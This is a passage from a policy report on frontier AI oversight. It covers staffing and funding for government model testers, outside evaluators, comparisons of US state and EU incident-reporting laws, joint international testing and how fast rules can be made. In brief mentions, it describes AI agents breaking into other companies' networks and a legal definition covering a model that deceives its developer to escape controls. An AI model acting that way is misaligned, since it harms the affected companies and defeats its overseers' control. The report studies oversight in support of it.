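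On 29 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026). It asked developers of the most advanced models about security, monitoring and independent evaluations, and more than 30 companies about copyright and training data. The office needs staff to read the answers, and eight think tanks have called for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, according to the Czech site AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026).

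### Who runs the American centre

The US centre has lost three chiefs in about a year, Straight Arrow News reported in July in *Third AI leader out in a year*. In April 2026, the White House forced out Collin Burns after four days as director because of his ties to Anthropic, where he had been a researcher. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. Since then, the head of the centre's parent institute has also been the centre's acting director.

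In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government implemented the executive order. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report, says some officials saw this as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over testing. The centre had already followed White House instructions to take down an announcement of its agreements with Microsoft, Google and xAI. In August, members of Congress began asking about the halt in publishing. The centre had still not resumed publishing by November, three months after the deadline for the order's testing framework.

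In October, the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. In November, the Associated Press described a looser arrangement, citing two former officials who said the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

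Critics fear that political appointees will change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, also objects that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

Others reply that closeness to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps money. This argument has some merit, since accurate findings are of little use if decision-makers ignore them. The centre seems to have tested Fable 5 days before the government took it offline in June, but Transformer found that its evaluations had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers and business leaders. Kratsios has also told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources, although its appropriation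 has not yet grown.

The British institute publishes test results despite its closeness to political leaders. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. It also published an embarrassing account of its own accident in July. So the ban on publishing seems more damaging to the American centre than the new reporting line. Congress could let the centre report to whomever the president chooses but require it to publish an unclassified summary of each assessment within a fixed time, which would make it illegal for an official to suppress a bad result.

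### How many reviews are open at once

The number of testers an agency needs depends on how many models it reviews at the same time. On average:

reviews open = releases per year × length of a review in years

Anthropic and OpenAI released at least six notable models between April and early September 2026: Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5, Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and Astra. Six in about five months is roughly 14 a year, or seven per company. If the other three of the roughly five frontier laboratories released models at the same rate, there would be about 36 releases a year. If each review took 30 days, the agency would have about three open on an average day (36 × 30/365). If each took 60 days, it would have about six.

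The average number of open reviews is a poor guide to staffing because releases cluster. If the 36 releases came at random times, more than three reviews would be open about 35% of the time, and six or more about 8% of the time. Real releases may cluster more than that because companies respond to their competitors. Two companies releasing 14 models a year between them would average only 1.2 open reviews. But three of the six models above came out in June, and with a 30-day review before each release, all three would have been under review at the same time at the start of the month.

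Suppose each review occupies six specialists full-time. An average day, with three open reviews, then requires 18 people, but a day with six requires 36, which was the size of the whole European safety unit in July. A unit of that size would have nobody left to build new tests, read incident reports or check developers' updates to models already on sale. An agency that hires only for the average will have to rush its reviews or miss its deadlines whenever releases bunch together.

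Agencies can reduce the peaks in their workload if they know when models are coming. Developers plan launches months ahead, so they could tell the agency their expected dates in confidence. EU officials already get some warning, because developers must notify the Commission when a model will cross the compute threshold. Specialists hired for the peaks can build tests in quiet weeks, so hiring them wastes less money than it seems to.

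### Paying specialists and borrowing them

Kratsios told Congress that people who can test frontier models could easily earn more in the private sector. The ordinary federal pay scale in Washington reached a maximum of about $195,000 in 2025. IFP says that the US centre would have to pay senior researchers and team leaders more than this, and that its parent institute already has special authority to do so. The government could therefore hire some people this way without new legislation.

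Pay rules can't solve the whole problem because a frontier developer can still outbid the government. The centre therefore has to attract people who want to do public work and expect it to matter. They may be put off because one director lasted four days and the centre can't publish what its staff discover. Obernolte's bill would put the centre into law, which might help recruitment even at $20 million a year by making the jobs more secure.

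Kratsios also wants specialists to serve "tours of duty", short appointments that bring in people who know how the newest models work. Other agencies or universities can lend staff at little cost, but IFP considers borrowed staff a stopgap that would not be enough even for its $26 million version of the centre. A virologist who leaves after a year takes along much of what they learned about testing models, and the centre has to train a replacement while reviews continue.

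Short appointments also create conflicts of interest. Someone who came from OpenAI may be too lenient towards its models or too hard on Anthropic's, and someone who hopes to work at either company next year has a reason not to annoy it. An agency can bar staff from decisions about former employers. With five large developers, a person barred from reviewing one company's models can still review those of the other four.

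Conflicts of interest involving future employers are harder to deal with. The government could forbid evaluators to join a developer for six months after they leave, but few specialists would accept that without pay. Six months' salary at the top of the ordinary scale is about $98,000, so if ten people left in a year, paying them all to wait would cost nearly a tenth of the centre's $10 million. Having a second team check important findings would cost less, and would prevent any single evaluator from clearing a model as a favour.

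Developers could pay for the reviews through fees. The FDA has charged drug companies for reviewing their applications since 1992, and in return it commits to target times for its decisions. At 36 reviews a year, IFP's $84 million budget would come to $2.3 million per model. If five developers split the budget equally, each would pay $16.8 million a year. That is about 3% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million, the threshold for California's heavier duties, and a far smaller share for the largest developers.

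Fees would make the centre less dependent on annual budget fights in Congress, but more dependent on the companies it judges. Congress has to renew the FDA's fees every five years, and the agency negotiates the terms with industry beforehand, so companies can regularly ask for faster decisions. The centre would also have only five payers, so losing one would seriously reduce its income. A fixed annual levy would be safer than a fee per review, because the centre would not lose money when it told a developer to wait. Voluntary gifts would be the worst option, because a developer could stop giving after an unwelcome finding. The proposed EPIC Act would create a foundation through which companies and philanthropies could make such gifts to support the centre's parent institute.

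### Evaluators outside the government

Federally funded research centres are run by universities or non-profits under long-term government contracts, so they can usually pay staff more than a government department can. The Federation of American Scientists, which wants these centres to assess AI models, admits that adding an assessor between the developer and the deciding agency takes time and money. If transferring the model and briefing the agencies on the results took a week, that would use almost a quarter of a 30-day review.

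The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a new centre of this kind under the Commerce Department. Taxpayers would pay for it, which avoids the problem with fees. But the department would be its sponsor and main customer, and the White House could presumably silence it, as it silenced CAISI, unless the contract guaranteed a right to publish.

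Private evaluators are already at work and can grow faster than a government office. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have promoted independent evaluation firms, but the Associated Press points out that AI companies can limit the evaluators' access or stop using them. This makes it hard for an evaluator to tell a customer that its model is unfit for release, and even harder to tell the public.

Several bills would therefore have a public authority license the evaluators. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the US centre license and oversee independent verification organisations. Developers would have to use one, but would not have to follow its recommendations. In California, SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general choose private bodies to certify models, and given certified developers a defence in some lawsuits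 over harm. AB 1405 was more modest, with a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct.

Supporters hope that private verifiers would keep pace with the industry and be harder for a president to control. Sexton points out that private firms have more trouble getting classified information than government testers do. A more serious problem is that the developer pays the verifier, which rewards leniency, and a legal defence like the one in SB 813 makes a lenient certificate even more valuable. A licensing authority could remove much of this pressure by assigning a verifier to each developer, collecting the fee itself and changing the assignment every few years. It should also receive the verifier's full report directly, so the developer can't edit it first.

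Licensing doesn't remove the need for government experts. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a non-profit that works on technology and civil rights, asked what role government testing has if companies hire their own evaluators. One answer is that officials have to test the evaluators. They could repeat a sample of each evaluator's work, or give the evaluator a model with a known hazardous ability and check whether the evaluator finds it. This takes fewer people than reviewing every model, but they have to be at least as skilled as the evaluators they check.

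Evaluators can also work inside the companies, as government staff would under the SAFE AI Act draft. They could watch a model during training, read its records and see how employees use it, long before the company submits it for review. They would already know something about the model when its release date approached, which would ease the peaks in their workload. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already stations resident inspectors at power plants.

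Placing six evaluators at each of five developers would take 30 people, slightly more than the US centre's entire appropriation would pay for at IFP's rate. Evaluators who share an office with a development team for years may also come to see problems the way the team does. The nuclear regulator limits how long an inspector may stay at one plant for this reason. An AI agency could rotate its evaluators among the developers, with strict rules against carrying trade secrets from one to the next.

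Working inside a company doesn't guarantee evaluators access to what they need. A company that invites them voluntarily can keep them out of a meeting, withhold a training log or end the arrangement. To avoid depending on the company's goodwill, embedded evaluators would need a statute that gives them the right to see any model or record they ask for, and a way to report a danger to the regulator without the company's permission.

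## What do regulators learn by comparing themselves with other countries?

A regulator can learn from officials abroad, who are trying to judge the same models from the same few developers. Scoring countries' readiness shows a government which arrangements it still needs to build. Comparing laws clause by clause helps people drafting a legal duty and companies that must comply with several versions of it. When countries test a model together, they learn whether one could rely on another's results instead of repeating the tests.

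### Scoring readiness

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, examines how well 24 countries are prepared for the risks of frontier AI. The conference is a Beijing-based organisation that grew out of China's annual internet forum. Its researchers chose 13 high-income countries, eight upper-middle-income ones, and Egypt, Ethiopia and India. They used 22 indicators, which they divided into 130 yes-or-no questions. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and official actions if they took place between January 2024 and that date.

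The researchers give each country one of five tiers on each indicator, S (the highest), A, B, C or D. They treat S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". They do not add up the tiers into a score for each country, and they warn against using the results as a ranking.

| Indicator | Countries in tier S or A, out of 24 |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | 16 |
| Monitoring signs of risk | 16 |
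| Taking part in international bodies and shared evaluation methods | 14 |
| Safety research and risk modelling | 11 |
| Disclosure and transparency reports | 10 |
| Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 |
| Reporting of incidents and near misses | 6 |
| Control over deployment | 5 |

These figures suggest that governments have found it easier to write standards than to collect accident reports or stop a dangerous release. That is plausible, but part of the gap comes from how countries qualify for each tier.

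A country reaches tier A for standard-setting if it has national AI standards, is a participating member of the international committee on AI standards, and has one other arrangement, such as a public plan for more standards. An international standard adopted word for word counts as a national standard. A country can therefore qualify before any company has applied its standards to a model.

Tier A for incident reporting is harder to reach. A country needs an official channel for reports, a legal duty to use it, and a public record since 2024 of officials dealing with a specific AI incident. A country that set up the channel and the duty last year but hasn't published a case gets a B. General rules on cyber incidents don't count unless they mention AI. So the 16 and the 6 aren't directly comparable, and a reader can't tell how much of the difference would remain if both indicators required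 proof of use.

Control over deployment is the indicator closest to pre-deployment regulation, and it also requires action. To reach tier A, a country must have rules that allow it to suspend, withdraw or restrict AI systems, and must have done so at least once since 2024. A government with strong powers that it has never needed to use can't get above B. Decisions by data-protection authorities count too. Italy's authority blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over privacy in January 2025, which seems to qualify as a restriction, though it is weak evidence of how Italy would handle a model that can break into hospital computer systems. The American suspension of Fable 5 presumably qualifies as well, because the criteria do not require the action to be lawful.

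The study does more than count documents, because the researchers sometimes require a record of action. But they don't check whether the action worked, so a reporting office meets the condition even if it has dealt with only one incident and handled it badly, just as it would if it had handled 50 well.

The indicators' names can also mislead. One is called "Mutual recognition of certification, dispute resolution, and cross-border enforcement capacity". A country can reach tier A on it through a joint investigation, a ruling against a foreign provider, and a procedure for cross-border complaints, without any arrangement for mutual recognition. Even so, fewer than 30% of the countries reached tier S or A.

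The researchers recorded a "no" whenever they found no public evidence for a fact. This penalises governments that publish little and leaves out anything secret. The NSA's classified test of hacking ability may be one of the more demanding tests any government applies to unreleased models, but an assessor relying on public sources can see only the order that created it.

The writing group that did the scoring came from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences and the conference itself, and China is one of the countries assessed. Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent are among the contributors. One of the two co-leads, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge, and Britain was also assessed. Bias could enter through the choice of facts. For example, a country gets credit if AI systems are filed or registered with the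 state, which China requires and the United States does not. The best protection is that the researchers published the criteria for every tier, so anyone who doubts a result can look for the evidence and score the country again. They do not report how often two assessors working separately agreed.

The Government AI Readiness Index, published by the consultancy Oxford Insights, measures how ready governments are to use AI in public services, which depends on things like data, infrastructure and a strong technology industry. The 2024 edition gave 188 governments a score out of 100, based on 40 indicators, and ranked the United States first. A country can top the index without having any statute on frontier models, so a minister who cites a readiness ranking should check what kind of readiness it measures.

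The World Internet Conference was right not to produce a total score, because an average would hide the difference between Britain's skilled testers and its lack of power to block a release. Officials can learn more from the 130 separate facts. For example, a government that gets a D for incident reporting can look up the conditions it has not met and see that it needs a channel for reporting incidents, a duty to report them and someone to respond.

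### Comparing laws clause by clause

When drafting a duty to report incidents, most legislatures start from another legislature's text. According to Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, California's SB 53 has already inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) in December 2025, three months after California's governor signed SB 53. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAISE Act's text as nearly identical to SB 53, but stricter in places.

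| | EU Code | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safety framework and model report go to the AI Office | Developer publishes a framework and a report on the model | Developer publishes and follows a framework that describes its tests and safeguards "in detail" |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
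| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (under the AI Act) | $1 million per violation | $3 million for a repeated violation |
| Start | Enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |

Suppose a developer discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that its agents have broken into another company's network, and the incident is reportable in New York, the EU and California. The developer has to report it to New York by Thursday 4 March. The EU Code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, so the developer should tell the AI Office by Saturday 6 March. Unless someone's life is in danger, California's deadline is 16 March, 12 days after New York's, even though New York modelled its law on California's.

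The company would probably write one report and send it to everyone by the earliest deadline. When several large markets regulate the same few developers, the developers tend to follow the strictest version of each duty in every market. A state can therefore speed up reporting elsewhere by shortening its own deadline, as New York may have done for California.

Laws can differ more in what they count as an incident than in how soon it must be reported. SB 53 covers the theft of a model's weights and the loss of control over a model, but only if they cause death or bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, and a model that deceives its own developer to escape controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. If agents broke into a company and copied some data, the incident might meet none of these conditions, in which case the 15-day deadline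 would not apply. The EU Code explicitly includes serious cybersecurity breaches. For the events of July 2026, when agents entered other companies' systems and nobody was hurt, the definition matters more than whether the deadline is three days or 15.

The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden large developers to release a frontier model if doing so created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That came close to a safety standard backed by a ban. The governor negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the text close to California's SB 53, though New York kept a faster reporting deadline and larger fines for repeat offences. SB 53 spread quickly, but in New York it replaced a stronger rule as well as filling a gap.

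Copying another state's law helps developers, who can comply with two nearly identical laws by writing one framework, and courts, which can learn from cases in the other state. But states can also copy each other's mistakes. If California's definition of an incident is too narrow, New York's may well be too narrow as well, and neither state will discover the problem by looking at the other. Two states that tried different definitions for three years would learn more about which one brings in useful reports.

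Zhang, Kodama and colleagues use the same kind of comparison to recommend that Chinese regulators require AI developers to have safety frameworks and test for catastrophic risks. China's emergency law divides the response to a disaster into four phases: prevention, monitoring, rescue and recovery. They argue that a safety framework fits the first two because the developer decides in advance which abilities would be dangerous and then keeps testing for them. Their clause-by-clause comparison identified both a duty that other jurisdictions impose and a place for it in existing Chinese procedure.

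They also see a global convergence on such frameworks, though their own evidence makes it look weaker in practice than on paper. Of the 20 companies that promised at the 2024 Seoul summit to publish a framework, eight had not done so, including all three Chinese signatories. They also cite a survey in which only three of 13 Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. Lawmakers in several countries have borrowed from company policies that the companies can still change. In February 2026, Anthropic, which had published the first framework of this kind in 2023, dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

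### Testing the same model together

Two countries with identical laws can still disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Their testers have to examine the same model to find out whether their methods give the same result. Such joint testing is one purpose of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes), which links government testing bodies from several countries.

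In one of the network's several joint exercises, early in 2025, members tested two open-weight models in ten languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu, to see whether the models would help with crime or reveal private information. Safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The testers also had AI systems grade the answers, and the AI grades sometimes differed from those of human reviewers. For regulators, this means that a British result in English may not apply to users in Kenya, and that two institutes can score the same answer differently if only one of them uses an AI grader.

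The network's July 2025 exercise tested AI agents. Singapore's institute led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK AI Security Institute led the work on hacking. The participants mainly wanted to learn how to run such tests and did not try to establish which model was safest. In February 2026, the network published a list of practices for automated evaluations that its members agreed on.

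It makes sense to compare methods first, because two competent teams can get different results from the same model. Suppose a model solves a hacking task in 30% of attempts. An institute that allows one attempt per task reports a 30% success rate. An institute that allows five independent attempts, and counts the task as solved if any attempt works, reports about 83% (1 − 0.7^5). Both figures are correct, but an official who compares them without reading the methods will think one institute has missed something.

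Differences in computing limits and safeguards have a similar effect. If one institute switches off the developer's filters and another leaves them on, they are measuring different things, so one would expect a large gap between their results.

Some disagreement between institutes' test results is due to chance. If a model solves a task half the time and two institutes each run it ten times in exactly the same way, their success rates will differ by 30 percentage points or more in about 26% of cases. With 100 runs each, a gap that large would almost never happen by chance. A joint test with only a few runs per institute can therefore make it seem that the institutes' methods give different results when they don't, or hide a real difference.

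Shared software removes some of these differences. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) note in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AI safety non-profits around the world have adopted the British institute's evaluation tools, and that ten other countries have set up similar institutes. If the institutes all use the same program to run an agent and record what it does, they can compare records to look for the reasons their results disagree. But they will also share any flaw in the program, so it helps if at least one institute builds its tests independently.

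Two countries working together can achieve more than a network exercise, because it is easier to share sensitive material with one trusted partner than with ten. The network's exercises have mostly produced better methods. In 2025, the American and British institutes worked together on security flaws in systems from OpenAI and Anthropic, and NIST (2025) reports that both companies made concrete security improvements as a result.

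Britain and Norway have begun more modestly. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, ministers who met on 12 November agreed to explore sharing good testing practice and knowledge about the risks of advanced systems. The two countries can do this without a developer's permission, and it may help Norway avoid a few years of trial and error, but it doesn't give Norwegian officials a model to test.

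### When one regulator accepts another's work

A small country doesn't have the resources to repeat every test, and a developer would rather not go through the same review in several countries. Both would benefit if regulators recognised one another's work, but so far the laws on frontier models allow very little of this.

SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that declares it will follow the designated federal standards then counts as complying with California's, and breaking the federal standards also breaks California's. The provision covers only incident reports and federal documents, so a report to New York or the EU doesn't satisfy California's requirement.

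The European Union does not treat compliance with American state law as compliance with the AI Act. A developer that has not signed the Code of Practice could submit the framework it wrote for California's SB 53 as evidence, but the Commission would judge it against European law. It would probably find gaps, because SB 53 requires less detail.

Medicines regulators can rely on each other's work without giving up the final decision. Since 2017, the United States and the European Union have accepted each other's inspections of drug factories. The FDA can rely on a European report about whether a factory in Ireland is clean, but it still decides for itself whether to approve the drug made there. Each side first spent years checking that the other's inspectors were competent.

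For AI, the natural equivalent of the factory inspection is the test result. The World Internet Conference suggests that governments begin with joint evaluations and only gradually explore recognising one another's results. It also says a verification record should include who carried out the assessment, what they tested, what risk remains and when someone should review it. For the record to be useful abroad, I would add the model's exact version and the computing limit.

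Even if the record were perfect, regulators would still have to decide for themselves whether to allow a release. Two governments can agree that a model solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks but disagree about whether that is acceptable, because one has well-defended hospitals and the other does not. A regulator can therefore reasonably use another country's measurements, but it should be more cautious about adopting that country's judgement of what is acceptable. British officials would also need to be able to stop relying on the American centre's results at once if the centre changed its methods or came under political pressure to soften a finding.

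### Who tests first

All of this depends on foreign testers having access to the model. Events in September 2026 showed how easily they could lose that access.

Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute its new Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, as the Financial Times first reported and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a September letter to a parliamentary committee. Later that month, Politico reported the likely reason. According to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, which relays Politico's report, the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with the British institute until the US government had tested them. A senior official said the White House wanted time to secure American systems first, "because they're American companies", and that this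 had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic said Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations.

The request applied to the order of testing and did not permanently exclude Britain. But when a model may be on sale within weeks, a second tester may not be able to test it before release. The immediate damage seems to have been limited to one model. De Zoete pointed out that his institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release and still had early access to some of the most capable models.

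On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position. *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, a Reuters report in the Business Times, says that spokespersons for Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) credits the reversal to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. It calls the earlier instruction an order, while Mint and Reuters call it a request. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, which had already lost 18 days of sales after a Commerce Department letter in June. Neither account of the reversal mentions a written agreement, so the White House could presumably make the same request again.

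The American position has some merit. A model that finds unknown flaws in widely used software is most dangerous before people fix them, and each additional tester is another place the model could leak from. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* reports that unauthorised parties had gained access to restricted models earlier in the year, and that this helped to change the White House's approach in June.

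However, excluding the British institute means that the better-equipped team sees the model later or not at all. The public also learns less, because the American centre no longer publishes its results. Allies might agree to have both teams test at the same time under the same security rules, and to notify American agencies immediately of any flaw in American systems. That would protect the United States about as well as testing first, as long as the British can keep a model secure.

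The European Union also had to wait for access, despite its stronger legal powers. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* mentions that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 in September after months of talks. Anthropic had released that model in June and had since replaced it with a newer version. Countries with less influence than Britain or the EU are even less likely to see an American model early.

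Rivalry between countries further limits what regulators can compare. China does not belong to the network that runs the joint tests. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, whose declared aims include safe AI development. If governments split into two groups, regulators will mostly compare methods within their own group, and nobody will know whether an American and a Chinese institute would get the same result from testing the same model. Open-weight models offer a partial way round this because anyone can download and test them. They are the obvious candidates for a test involving both sides, but that test would take place after the models had been released.

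Cavanaugh and Camilleri wrote in mid-November, a month after the reversal, that the British institute's way of working had been under threat and still depends on developers' goodwill. Parliament could give the institute a legal right to test any model that a company wants to sell in Britain. This would help if a company hesitated because testing is inconvenient, but less if the American government told it to wait. The company could then obey both governments by delaying the model's British release, and British users would face attacks from a model that their own officials had not been able to examine.

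## Can rule-making keep pace with release schedules?

Enacting a legal right to test models takes time, in Britain or elsewhere, and developers keep releasing models in the meantime. The European Union took more than five years to get from a proposed AI law to enforceable rules on general-purpose models. By one well-known measure, a model usually remains the most capable in the world for about seven weeks.

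### How long rules take and how long models last

The seven-week figure comes from the research organisation Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines several measures of language models into one score. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year and the next-longest lead lasted just over three months. Between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times.

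| Rule | Starting point | Takes effect | Time taken | In seven-week leads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Proposal, April 2021 | Commission can enforce, August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | 39 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Proposal, April 2021 | December 2027 or August 2028 | 6 years 7 months or 7 years 3 months | 49 or 54 |
| California's SB 53 | Bill introduced, January 2025 | January 2026 | Just under a year | 7 |
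| Testing framework under Executive Order 14409 | Order signed, June 2026 | Agencies' deadline, August 2026 | 60 days | 1 |

The comparison depends on the starting date. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no rules on general-purpose models because ChatGPT came out the following year. Negotiators agreed on such rules in December 2023, and the Commission could enforce them 32 months later. SB 53 looks quick if the count leaves out SB 1047, a stricter bill that the same sponsor introduced in February 2024 and the governor vetoed that September. Counting from SB 1047, California took almost two years.

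The EU's high-risk duties cover uses such as software that ranks job applicants. Companies needed detailed technical standards to comply, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to finish these by April 2025. The standards bodies missed that deadline, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties, a month before they were due to apply. Leaving the details to a standards body can therefore help a legislature pass a law sooner, but the law's duties may still be delayed until the standards are ready.

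The faster rules in the table also require less. The White House could set a 60-day deadline because it needed no vote in Congress, but the resulting framework is voluntary. SB 53 mostly requires disclosure, while the EU can order a recall.

A binding federal law would probably take longer than California's. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster. Democrats will have 56 seats in January, so they would need at least four Republican votes to pass a bill, which the president could still veto. AP reports that lawmakers have not decided whether federal rules should override state ones, or whether to create a new Senate committee for AI. Wiblin suggests attaching popular measures to bills that Congress has to pass, such as the annual defence bill, because presidents find those bills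 hard to veto. This is quicker, but members get less time to examine each provision in such a long bill.

### What a delay costs

The length of task that models can complete shows how fast they improve better than the number of times the top-ranked model changes, since a rival can take the lead by a fraction of a point. If that length doubles every T months, and L months pass between the drafting of a rule and its first use, officials will apply the rule to models that can complete tasks 2^(L/T) times as long as models could when it was drafted.

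Recent estimates of T for software and hacking tasks range from four to five months. The table uses four months and, for comparison, eight months, the UK AI Security Institute's November 2025 estimate for hacking.

| Delay | Task length doubles every 4 months | Task length doubles every 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 2 months | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 1 year | 8 times | 2.8 times |
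| 2 years | 64 times | 8 times |

A delay of a month or two hardly matters on this measure, but two years matters a great deal. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that early government action on AI was "at least a year out of step" with progress. With a four-month doubling time, the measure grows eightfold in a year.

Rules also become more outdated between revisions. If officials take a year to write a rule and then revise it once a year, it will be a year out of date when it takes effect and two years out of date just before its first revision. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, it will have grown 64-fold in those two years. Drafters can write for the models they expect, but then they depend on a forecast. If they plan two years ahead and assume a doubling time of eight months when the real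 one is four, they will prepare for an eightfold increase instead of a 64-fold one.

Nobody knows whether the doubling will continue for another two years. METR, whose measurements made this kind of trend well known, says its results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models are already at that limit.

More importantly, a model that can complete tasks eight times as long isn't eight times as dangerous. Suppose an attack on a corporate network takes an expert 20 hours. A model that improves from one-hour to eight-hour tasks still can't finish it alone, but one that only doubles its task length, from 12 hours to 24, probably can. For a novice trying to make a virus, laboratory skill may matter more than the model's task length. The formula shows how outdated the drafters' assumptions about the models will be, which is a reason to keep those assumptions out of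 the rule.

### Ways to change a rule faster

A legislature can delegate the details to officials, as the EU did when it let the Commission change the compute threshold. The European Parliament and the member governments normally have three months to object to such a change, which is far quicker than amending the AI Act. In the United States, an agency usually has to publish a proposed rule and answer public comments, which often takes a year or more. Since a Supreme Court decision in 2024, American courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so Congress would have to spell out what the agency may change. Delegation is less democratic, because unelected officials make decisions that matter as much as the original law. Officials may also be slow to act, as the Commission has been with its threshold.

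Scheduled reviews, like California's annual one, make a rule harder to forget, but they do not force anyone to change it. California's Legislature still has to find time to act on the recommendations. Frequent changes are also hard on developers. A company that builds a testing programme around one definition in January might have to revise it if the definition changes in the autumn, when its next model is half trained.

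A code of practice is easier to revise than a statute. Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, recommends that AI companies develop risk management the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, seeing what goes wrong and improving it. He thinks doing the research properly first "could easily take decades", and he accepts that the early versions will be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics should focus less on rigour and more on how often a company revises its framework and whether it eventually resolves the questions it listed as open.

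Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, was writing mainly about companies' voluntary commitments. The approach is harder to defend when the government can fine someone for breaking the first version of a rule. It also makes rules as easy to weaken as to strengthen. Anthropic weakened its own commitments in February, when it dropped its promise to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. A regulator could keep most of the speed by letting officials tighten or clarify a code quickly but requiring a public explanation and a longer consultation before they relax it.

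Another option is to decide now what must happen when a model reaches a certain ability. If a law requires secure storage and an outside review for any model able to take over a defended corporate network, legislators do not have to amend it when such a model appears. But someone has to be able to tell that a model has reached that ability, and if no test exists, the rule has to wait until researchers develop one. In June the Institute for Security and Technology criticised a proposed federal framework because its main requirements relied on methods that did not exist yet, including ways to measure self-improvement and loss of control. The institute thought that single sentences in the proposal covered several years of work.

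Expiry dates work in the opposite way, by ending a rule unless the legislature renews it. This removes obsolete rules and forces a debate, but it can also remove useful ones. The main US law protecting companies that share information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025 because Congress was deadlocked over government funding, and it was not renewed until mid-November. If a rule on dangerous models had lapsed for the same six weeks, developers could have released models without complying with it.

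Emergency orders, such as the Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5, are the fastest instrument. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the government's handling of Fable and Mythos and then of GPT-5.6 as "improvised regulation", and reports that officials privately admitted they could not stay out of it entirely. Improvising produced a secret order with a doubtful legal basis. An expiry date would suit emergency orders much better than it suits ordinary rules. For example, an order could lapse after 60 days unless the agency published its reasons and a court or Congress let it continue.

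Legislators can also draft bills for an emergency before it happens. Wiblin expects that another shocking incident could make politicians ten or 100 times more willing to act, but that the typical legislator involved would then know much less about AI and might want to punish the companies. He therefore wants people to write good bills while they have time to think. Drafting early takes few resources and could save months in an emergency, but a bill written beforehand may address the wrong kind of incident.

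### Rules that age slowly

A rule goes out of date when it contains facts about current models that stop being true. A threshold of 10^25 operations contains such a fact, as does a requirement to use a particular training method or pass a named benchmark. A duty to protect a model's weights from theft contains no such fact, so it will make as much sense for a model released in 2030 as for GPT-6 Astra, although the security will have to be better. The same is true of duties to keep records of what agents do, to report break-ins, to protect employees who raise concerns, and to be able to shut a system down.

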